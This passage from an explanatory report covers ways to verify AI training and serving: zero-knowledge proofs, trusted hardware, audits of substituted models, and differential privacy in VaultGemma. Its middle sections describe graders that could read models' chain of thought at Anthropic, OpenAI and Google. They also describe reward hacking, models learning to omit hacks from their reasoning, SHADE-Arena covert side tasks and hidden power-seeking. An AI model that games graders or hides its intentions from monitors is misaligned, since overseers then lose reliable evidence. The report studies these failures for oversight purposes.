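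Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove with a small LoRA add-on and 31.2 seconds with one twice as large. The proofs also require rounded arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%. Akgül and colleagues do not give the name or size of the base model, so it is hard to judge how much computation the method would need for a model that a hospital might use. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a similar zero-knowledge proof for LoRA. Both systems start from an existing model and prove nothing about its pretraining.

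### Certifying a score instead of the training

Liang and colleagues leave out the training history altogether. Their audit has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on medical text, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to a checkpoint.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the checkpoint on them, reports the score and proves that the committed weights produce it.

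The developer has to fix the weights before it sees the test texts, so it can't train on those texts. The auditor knows the model's architecture but never sees the weights or the training data.

Liang and colleagues estimated that proving a score on 512 tokens of text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The proving times cover only the main operations. The researchers timed each type of operation on synthetic numbers of the right dimensions, then added up the times according to how often each model uses it, rather than timing complete audits. They interpolated some of the times for the comparison across model sizes.

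Commitment time is counted separately. Committing to the weights took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, and at the reported rate it would take about half an hour for 13 billion weights. The developer does this once per model, but each audit also needs new commitments to the intermediate results. The experiments do not include a certified score for an actual model. If each of 3,000 test questions needed its own 131-second proof, auditing the largest model would take four and a half days. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which is not quite the model customers would use.

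A certificate of this kind covers a model's score but not how the model was trained, because very different training histories can lead to the same score. A developer that trained on pirated textbooks or skipped its planned safety training could pass as easily as one that followed its published recipe. In effect, the certificate is a population-level evaluation whose arithmetic outsiders can trust without seeing the model. Like any such evaluation, it can miss a backdoor. Because the auditor supplies the text being scored, the score can show how much probability the model gives to a pharmacist's correct answer, but not whether the model would write a correct answer itself.

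### Is the served model the certified one?

The hospital's chatbot sends each question to the provider's servers and gets text back. The provider could certify one model and then save money by serving a smaller one, or by storing the weights less precisely. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 audit of nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. At 11 of the 31 endpoints tested, the answers had a different statistical distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights, though the difference may not have been deliberate.

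Customers can run that test themselves only because Meta's weights are public. With a closed model, they can compare the service's answers only with its own earlier ones. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes a cheaper test that identifies a model by the distribution of its one-token answers to everyday questions. The checker still needs reference answers from the genuine model.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose spot checks for closed models. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision weights and returns, with every answer, a commitment to a log of the computation behind the model's choices. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and demands a proof only after receiving the answer, when the provider can no longer use a better model. The check runs the committed model on the same tokens and measures how far its next-token probabilities are from the logged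 ones. Rounding causes small differences even in an honest service, but a substitute model or coarser arithmetic causes many more large ones.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the check recognises only 1% of the cheated answers but never raises a false alarm. Each audited query then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. For 95% confidence, the number of queries *N* must satisfy

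(1 − 0.001)^*N* = 0.05, so *N* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

The number of queries the auditor needs stays the same whether the provider answers a million questions a day or a billion, but it depends on how often the provider cheats. If the provider cheats on 1% of requests, the auditor would need about 30,000 queries.

In the experiments, the check flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers when the server used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and between 42% and 99% when it used a smaller model. At 42%, about 70 queries would be enough. The researchers saw no false alarms and estimated the rate at less than one in 100,000. To protect honest providers, they would still tolerate up to three flagged answers a day. Under that rule, 3,000 daily queries would catch the provider in the example on only about 35% of days, but would almost certainly catch it within a month.

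A regulator with a clean record of such audits could say that any cheating by the provider probably didn't affect a large share of requests. That conclusion doesn't extend to a particular answer that nobody audited. For example, a provider that used a cheaper model only for questions about one rare drug could easily escape detection.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) attaches a proof to an individual answer. The provider commits to the weights, the hidden instructions and the rule for picking tokens, and the proof covers randomly chosen blocks of the computation. Even a perfect proof would not show that the answer, such as a recommended dose, was right. At the default settings, the provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. If half of the blocks are bad, 105 random checks miss all of them with probability 2^−105. Song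 allows for a provider that makes 2^64 attempts, which leaves at most a 2^−41 chance that any of them succeeds. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% replaces each set of 105 checks with 691, and the work rises roughly in proportion. Song defends the default by arguing that realistic cheating, such as sending a question to a cheaper model, affects nearly all of the computation.

Linking a served answer to a certified model also requires both checks to refer to the same weights. In the published designs, however, zkLLMPoT commits to a whole-number copy of the weights, while IMMACULATE commits to the full-precision original. Without a further proof that the two versions came from the same checkpoint, a provider could get one model certified and then faithfully serve another.

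Customers can't add any of these proofs on their own. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that every cryptographic or hardware method of checking on a provider needed the provider's cooperation. A hospital would have to ask for that cooperation in its contract, or a regulator would have to require it.

### What trusted hardware adds

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that even its operator can't read or alter. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can check this signature remotely before sending any data, a procedure called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup for large models in which the processor and the GPU each supply a signed report and encryption protects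 the traffic between GPUs. If the attested software also checks the hash of the weights, the customer can confirm that the service is running the certified checkpoint.

The main advantage of trusted hardware is that it slows the model down little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Guo and colleagues cite a higher figure of about 20%, but that is still far less than the slowdown from a cryptographic proof. Trusted hardware also protects every answer instead of a sample. Guo and colleagues present their own method as an alternative to trusted hardware, but their prototype runs its check inside an Intel trusted environment instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof. The check took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the question.

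Trusted hardware can also support audits of training and testing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses it to run safety benchmarks without exposing the model. In AFTUNE, a system from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the client uses the trusted hardware to recompute selected blocks of a fine-tuning run or of the computation behind an answer.

In exchange, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Song, that includes trusting the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Physical access is another weak point, because the provider may keep the machines in its own building. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Nvidia did not claim at the time that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Attestation is therefore more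 convincing against a provider that cuts corners than against one willing to tamper with its own hardware.

Few customers of large models can currently get confidential inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it surveyed offered Nvidia's version through their APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference. Technical limits don't seem to be the only obstacle, since Zhou and colleagues describe Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a production service that combines attestation with published software images.

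### The largest scale shown so far

Complete zero-knowledge proofs of single answers are still slow. Zhou and colleagues report that the 2024 system zkLLM handles models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes per proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's alternative takes milliseconds, but it checks only a sample of the computation and reveals some of the weights. *Sable* (2026) proves answers from a 32-billion-weight model without hiding the weights. It also reports that another system, FlashProve, produces zero-knowledge proofs for a much larger model that uses only part of its weights for each token.

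*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports the largest sampled proof in this group, for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. The test used a context of only eight tokens and proved 5 of the computation's 163 chunks, 3 of them chosen at random. If the provider had altered one chunk, the three random picks would have had about a 2% chance of including it. The reported figures imply a total running time of more than 13 hours, 97.4% of which was spent producing the answer in a form suitable for proof.

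| Method | What a successful check shows | What the checker sees | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | Selected fine-tuning steps match the sealed record | Model, checkpoints and training batches | Full audit at 7 billion weights, exact replay at 14 billion |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Fine-tuning followed the manifest on committed data | Manifest and commitments | Model size not given |
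| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | A committed model gets a stated score on chosen texts | Architecture, texts and score | 13 billion weights, added up from separate operations |
| IMMACULATE (Guo and colleagues) | The provider probably isn't cheating on a large share of requests | Answers, commitments and measured differences | 70 billion weights, with the check in trusted hardware |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | More than half of the computation behind an answer fits the committed model | Answer, commitment and proof | 0.6 billion weights in 450 seconds, 4 billion in a reduced test |
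| Attested GPU (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | The service is running the stated software | Signed hardware report | 70 billion weights |

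## Training errors found late: graded reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

A developer can be honestly mistaken about its own training. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, each disclosed that part of its training had broken a rule it meant to follow. Google published measurements from a small run with the same fault. Exact replay or a cryptographic proof would probably not have exposed these errors. The code did not do what the developers intended, but the computers ran it as written, so every hash would have matched.

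### Why the grader should not read the reasoning

Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and automatic monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. OpenAI found that its reasoning models often state such plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

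Lowering the reward whenever a plan like that appears can train a model to leave the plan out of its reasoning while still acting on it. Suppose the hospital's chatbot is still in training, and its reasoning about a child's medicine includes the sentence "I'll give the adult dose, since the grader only checks the format". A grader that reads this marks the answer down, and the training algorithm makes similar attempts less likely. The model can then avoid the penalty either by working out the child's dose or by giving the adult dose again and leaving out the sentence. If training strengthens the second habit, the dose is still wrong and the monitor no longer has the sentence as evidence.

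Developers therefore try to show the grader only the answer and the model's actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, warned that monitorability, the degree to which an observer can detect misbehaviour, may be fragile. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include all three companies. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises against training chains of thought to "look nice".

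*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures and specifies that the run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the vocabulary stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

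Tracking only the vocabulary would have suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks instead rose in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would fall only from 89 to 80. A careful reader could still have found most of the hacks, but a word count would have shown a fall instead of a rise.

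### The error at Anthropic

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one scored attempt at a task. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), reward code could read the chain of thought in about 8% of the episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. A technical error in some environments, which are training tasks with their own tools and grading code, caused this. The affected environments covered office work, using a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Some of the graders that received the reasoning were preference models, which predict which answers people would prefer. The same error had already affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

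Before training, Anthropic checked its environments for tasks that a model could cheat on and instructions that didn't match the reward, and it fixed numerous problems. It also monitored the model's behaviour during training. When it tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic reward hacks, the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. But neither the checks nor the monitoring seems to have been aimed at faults in the training infrastructure that give a grader more text than it should see.

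Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning. When researchers replaced its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not suffer, so on those problems it was not using the wording to carry hidden information. Results were less reassuring on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview's success rate was about 3.8%, up from about 0% for previous models. But it was also much more capable than those models, so the increase may be unrelated to the grading error.

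Anthropic judged that its errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but conceded that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### How many episodes would an inspector have to read?

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, was harsher in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which lists two earlier incidents. In the first, graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. In the second, a technical error exposed reasoning to the graders in less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported that error in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have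 reworked its process at that point, at least enough to stop reasoning from reaching the graders again.

Redwood proposes a simple check in which someone reads exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. The odds are calculated as they are for random replays of Open-1B's steps. With 8% of episodes affected, all 100 checks miss the fault with probability 0.92^100 ≈ 0.00024, or about once in 4,000 times. Even 36 episodes would give a 95% chance of finding it. For the smaller error, with 0.01% of episodes affected, the chance of finding it in 100 episodes is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 episodes.

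Choosing samples more carefully makes errors easier to find. Redwood suggests concentrating some of the inspection on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. If all the episodes with the smaller error had fallen in the last 1% of the run, 1% of the episodes in that stretch would have been faulty, and 100 checks there would have had a 63% chance of finding at least one. The larger error affected particular environments, so an inspector could also have read one episode from each environment. That method finds any fault that affects every episode in an environment, however rarely the environment appears.

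These figures assume that inspectors recognise the fault when they see it. Redwood adds that someone must have told them graders should not see the reasoning, and suspects that miscommunication may have been part of the problem. A program can check for the fault without relying on an inspector's judgement, by changing only the reasoning in a stored episode and running the grader again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader can see the reasoning.

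Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the error in the 4.6 models, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a process that caught most faulty environments before training. These are an outsider's guesses. Redwood also suggests that many groups inside Anthropic built environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, but it describes this account as wild speculation.

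The failure's importance depends partly on how Anthropic used the reasoning. The company writes that it has little confidence in any leading model to give a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, and it based its safety assessment mostly on other evidence. Redwood Research accepts this and does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It worries about later models, whose developers may rely on such measurements to decide whether to continue, while AI systems do more of the development and people check less of it. That concern seems fair even though the error's direct effect may have been small, because the process failed at something the company had said it was avoiding, and failed again after a warning.

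### OpenAI's scan of its past training runs

In the same article, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. Redwood had heard that OpenAI staff put a lot of effort into this, and OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. It cited o3, an older reasoning model, as an example. OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 23 April 2026) called monitorability an important part of the company's safety strategy and said the company aimed to avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

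In May, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had access to the models' reasoning too. It had given Redwood Research an early draft of its findings. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects this kind of grading and running it over previous training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader, a language model, scored 1.5% of episodes. Inspecting 100 random episodes would have found a fault of that size about 78% of the time.

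Redwood's praise was reasonable given the evidence it had, but candid reasoning from o3 could not show how OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4. A grader that affects 1.5% of episodes may not count as strong pressure, so OpenAI could still have kept to the wording of its stated aim. But a customer who took that aim to mean that no grader had read the reasoning would have been wrong.

The scan was possible because enough records survived to show what the graders could see. Anthropic could likewise trace its error back through two earlier models and say which kinds of task it affected. A developer that had kept only the final weights could not have done either.

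### Did the grading do any damage?

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards. A monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

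The score comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A monitor tries to detect some property of the model's behaviour, and the researchers measure how often it is right. The metric, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

score = share of true cases that the monitor flags × share of other cases that it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. As with any population-level evaluation, the score can stay the same while something rare changes.

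Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the disclosure had raised. The remaining doubt is about effects too small for these measurements to detect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning but have slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of episodes, so OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grades. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 1% of 1.5% of episodes, or 1.5 in 10,000. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1.5 billion would be affected.

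In Redwood's hypothetical example of what such a small effect could do, the model mentions wanting to gain power in 0.1% of the episodes with the faulty grader, and the grader penalizes it only in those episodes. That would be 15 episodes in a million (the review gives 150 because of a multiplication error). Over the run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change. Redwood thinks it is unlikely, perhaps 3%, that training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. Even if it did, Redwood expects the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had the wrong goals.

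The central question is therefore how much grading it takes to change what a model writes. OpenAI ran several experiments on this, all but one with more affected samples than any of the released models had. Various properties of the reasoning did not change. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but asked for experiments on rare admissions, which might respond to training at a different speed.

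OpenAI responded to the review by editing its post to answer all of Redwood's most important questions. It asked for trust on some points. Staff told Redwood that the power-seeking example was unlikely but could not share the justification, and the total amount of reinforcement learning is a commercial secret. Redwood judged the post very reasonable for a reader who assumes the best about the missing information, somewhat weaker for one who ignores every claim made without evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects OpenAI of selecting what to report. Regulators often have to take the last attitude, because they need rules that also work for less forthcoming companies.

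### A clean record would still leave other causes

A model can be hard to monitor even if no grader saw its reasoning during training. Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, so a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning can pass from one generation to the next. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcripts had also passed through filters that could read the chain of thought. A record of one model's training is therefore incomplete without the records of the earlier models it learned from.

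Training on answers alone can also affect the reasoning. In its article on Anthropic, Redwood Research guesses that something like this matters more than accidental grading. It thinks Claude models do not distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so pressure on one affects the other. In its review of OpenAI's evidence, it warns companies and activists, for similar reasons, against focusing too much on accidental grading.

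Later research supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what the reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase their control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Pre-deployment tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

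Tests can also be developed too late to inform a release. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for measuring this did not exist yet.

### What a hospital or a regulator could ask for

The hospital could not have found any of these errors from its side of the service. According to Anthropic, users see automatic summaries of the model's reasoning, and even the full text would not show what a grader had read months earlier. The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend publishing internal chains of thought, because publication could give developers a reason to make them look good. Anthropic also removed some text from its update's discussion of the 8% error to protect intellectual property. Its internal stress-testing team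 can read the full version, and the company planned to give some external reviewers access too.

A regulator could require developers to keep the exact grader inputs for a random sample of episodes, with enough detail to identify the environment and the stage of training. An inspector could then draw episodes from that sample without seeing the weights or the rest of the data. If 3,000 episodes showed no errors, the inspector could put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share affected, as with the hospital's 3,000 test answers. That would rule out errors as large as those in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not the smaller one in Opus 4.6.

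The choice of automatic test also matters. The reasoning hardly affected the scores from OpenAI's graders, so a program that rewrites the reasoning and checks whether the score changes might have missed the fault. A program that searches the grader's input for the reasoning would find the fault even if the reasoning had no effect on the score. The hospital could ask its provider to run that search on every training run, including those of the older models whose text went into the new one, and report the results.

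## VaultGemma: a training method that limits what any output can reveal

In the cases so far, even someone with a perfect record of training could have concluded little about any particular output. Training with differential privacy is an exception, because a theorem limits how much any one piece of training text can affect anything the model later produces. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, which Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy.

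The theorem is useful because language models can repeat passages of their training text word for word, including personal information. If the training data of the hospital's chatbot included a leaked discharge letter, a stranger might be able to extract the patient's phone number.

### The definition

Imagine training a model twice with the same method, once on a dataset *D* that contains the letter and once on a dataset *D*′ that doesn't. The method *M* is differentially private if, for every two datasets that differ in one text and every set of outcomes *S*,

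P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *M*(*D*) is the model produced by training on *D*. The method adds noise during training, so the model is partly random, and P is the probability over that randomness. *S* can be any set of possible models, such as all those that would reveal the phone number. *ε* (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, so a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit. The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped.

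VaultGemma has an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. Suppose a model that never saw the letter has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right phone number. Since e^2 ≈ 7.39, training on the letter can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus roughly one in ten billion for *δ*.

The limit is much weaker for things that are easy to guess. Suppose a model that never saw the letter would have a 50% chance of saying that the patient has diabetes. Multiplying by 7.39 gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. Applying the swapped inequality to the opposite answer does set one. The chance of not saying "diabetes" must stay above 50% / 7.39 ≈ 6.8%, so the chance of saying it can rise to about 93%.

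### Why later use can't weaken the bound

The training method outputs the full set of weights, and everything a user does with the model starts from those weights. *Post-processing* is any such later computation *f*. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), *f*(*M*(*D*)) satisfies the definition with the same *ε* and *δ*. This is because the result of *f* falls in a set *T* exactly when the model falls in the set of models that *f* maps into *T*, and the definition already covers every set of models.

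An attacker can therefore download the weights, ask a billion questions or fine-tune the model on other text, and the chance that any of this reveals the number is still at most 7.4 in a million. The limit doesn't apply if a later step uses the letter itself, as when a chatbot finds the letter on the web and quotes it.

The probability is an average over the noise in training, but a hospital uses one model with fixed weights. Before training, there was only a small chance of producing a model that reveals the number. The hospital can't use the theorem to determine whether its model reveals it.

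### How private training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, give its steps, which the software repeats throughout training:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples and calculate a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length *C*. With *C* = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8).
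3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation *σC* to each number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
4. Use the result to update the weights.

Clipping limits how far one example can move the weights, and the noise makes that movement hard to detect. Google used a *σ* of about 0.61, so the noise in any one direction was typically smaller than the largest contribution a single example could make. Much of the protection came from the random batches. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each batch had about 518,000 sequences. Each sequence therefore had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch, and an attacker wouldn't know which of the 100,000 steps had used it.

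A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total privacy loss. The simplest rule is to add up the *ε* of every step, but 100,000 steps at 0.01 each would give a useless total of 1,000. Accountants instead use the whole probability distribution of the loss, which gives a much smaller provable total.

### What happens when a text appears more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, not a person or even a whole document. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software split long documents into several sequences, and that some documents could enter the training data up to seven times. Each copy counts as a separate text under the guarantee.

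If *k* sequences contain the phone number, the general bound replaces e^*ε* with e^(*kε*), and *δ* grows too. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance without any of them, the limits at *ε* = 2 are:

| Sequences containing the number | Highest probability the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 403 in a million |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | No limit |

These are worst cases, and actual leakage may be far lower. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records should ask for a guarantee that covers everything about one patient. Sinha and McKenna likewise recommend protecting whole users when the data clearly maps to users.

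The guarantee also depends on what counts as a one-text difference. Google's calculation compares training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place. An attacker might want to know which of two versions of a letter was in the data. Swapping one version for the other counts as two changes, one to the blank and one from it, so *ε* can double to 4 and the factor can rise from 7.4 to 55. *Beyond Membership* (2025) used this kind of substitution to audit models trained on ordinary datasets and measured leakage above the bound for adding or removing a record.

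Google also tested for memorisation directly by giving VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. It did so for none of them, while every earlier Gemma model and Gemma 3 had a detectable rate. By the 3/*n* rule, this result supports an upper bound of about three in a million for samples of this kind. The test covers only near-verbatim copying, so a model could pass it and still reveal a patient's diagnosis in different words.

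### The cost in capability

VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which is more than 130 times as many as Open-1B. It still scored only 11.2 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, while its ordinary counterpart, Gemma 3 1B, scored 39.8 and GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019, scored 6.0. On easy science questions it scored 51.8, compared with 71.3 for Gemma 3 and 51.1 for GPT-2. Sinha and McKenna describe it as comparable in usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

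Private training also makes models less accurate when they write at length. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, the Wikipedia articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 50.4% of Gemma 3's and 39.1% of GPT-2's, even though they were written after GPT-2's release.

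Some loss of knowledge is unavoidable, because clipping and noise affect a patient's phone number and a rare drug's maximum dose in the same way. Ramesh and colleagues trained small models on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At *ε* = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at *ε* = 13 or below, the model didn't learn even facts repeated that often. The thresholds would be different for a dataset as large as VaultGemma's, but a hospital can't expect a privately trained model to remember a dose that appears in only one leaflet.

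### The weights don't show whether anyone added the noise

The theorem applies only if the developer followed the method, so this output guarantee depends on process assurance. Noise makes a model worse, which gives developers a reason to cheat. Ge and colleagues list several ways to cheat, including weakening the clipping, reducing the noise, reusing old noise and applying the method to only some of the training steps.

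Exact replay, as with Open-1B, doesn't suit VaultGemma because the auditor would need the private data and the random numbers used to generate the noise. Anyone who has those numbers can subtract the noise. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem, but Ge and colleagues put their overhead at more than 1,000 times even for some models with 10 million weights.

Their own design uses trusted hardware. An isolated part of an ordinary processor generates the noise, updates the weights and recomputes a random sample of an untrusted GPU's work. This slowed training on language tasks by 4% to 15%. A developer could probably cheat on a few dozen steps without being caught. The researchers tried attacks at that level and gained little, though they don't claim to have covered every possible attack.

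Google has since applied a similar idea to the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted data that only specified programs can decrypt, inside trusted hardware. Before uploading, each phone checks that the rules naming those programs appear in a public log. Outsiders can read the training program there and confirm that it adds the noise. In a live test, an English model with a third of the existing model's privacy budget performed about as well on measures such as typing speed. But the largest model trained this way so far has 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

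VaultGemma came with no such evidence. A hospital that downloads the weights can truthfully say that Google reports training them with *ε* ≤ 2, but it can't independently confirm that Google did so.

### Auditing a claim of privacy

Honest developers make mistakes too, and an audit can expose some of them. The auditor plays an attacker who tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. For any such attack, the definition implies

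true positive rate ≤ e^*ε* · false positive rate + *δ*

At *ε* = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the absent texts can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of the included ones. If the auditor's attack does better, the claimed *ε* is false.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used this to test a method with a claimed *ε* of 0.21. They trained 100,000 small image classifiers on a standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled picture. Their attack flagged the picture in 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. The ratio is about 28, but an *ε* of 0.21 allows only about 1.2. Even after a generous allowance for chance, *ε* had to be above 2.79. The code had divided by the batch size one time too many, which made the noise thousands of times too small.

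Training 200,000 large language models for an audit is infeasible, but an auditor can test a single training run with made-up texts called canaries. The auditor adds a random selection of them to the training data and later guesses which ones the model saw. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) included 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000. They had a model write unusual text in the style of the private data so that the canaries would be realistic and easy to memorise.

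A single run gives much weaker evidence about a model with strong privacy. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) found that at a claimed *ε* of 1, the measured lower bounds were close to zero and varied widely between runs. A low bound may mean the model is private or only that the attack was poor, so these audits are better at refuting a claim than at confirming one.

Inspecting the code can find errors that attacks miss. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software on pairs of datasets that differed in one record, using the same random noise for both. Any other difference between the runs pointed to a possible leak. They found 13 violations across 12 open-source libraries. They detected none in JAX Privacy, which supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise components, but caution that a clean result doesn't prove the code correct.

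Even when the code is correct, the reported *ε* may also belong to a different procedure. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) found that developers commonly shuffle the data into batches but report the *ε* for independent random sampling, and that the two values can differ substantially. The VaultGemma team also started with simpler batches, then switched to random sampling using a method from *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024).

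### Why there is no such theorem for truth or harmlessness

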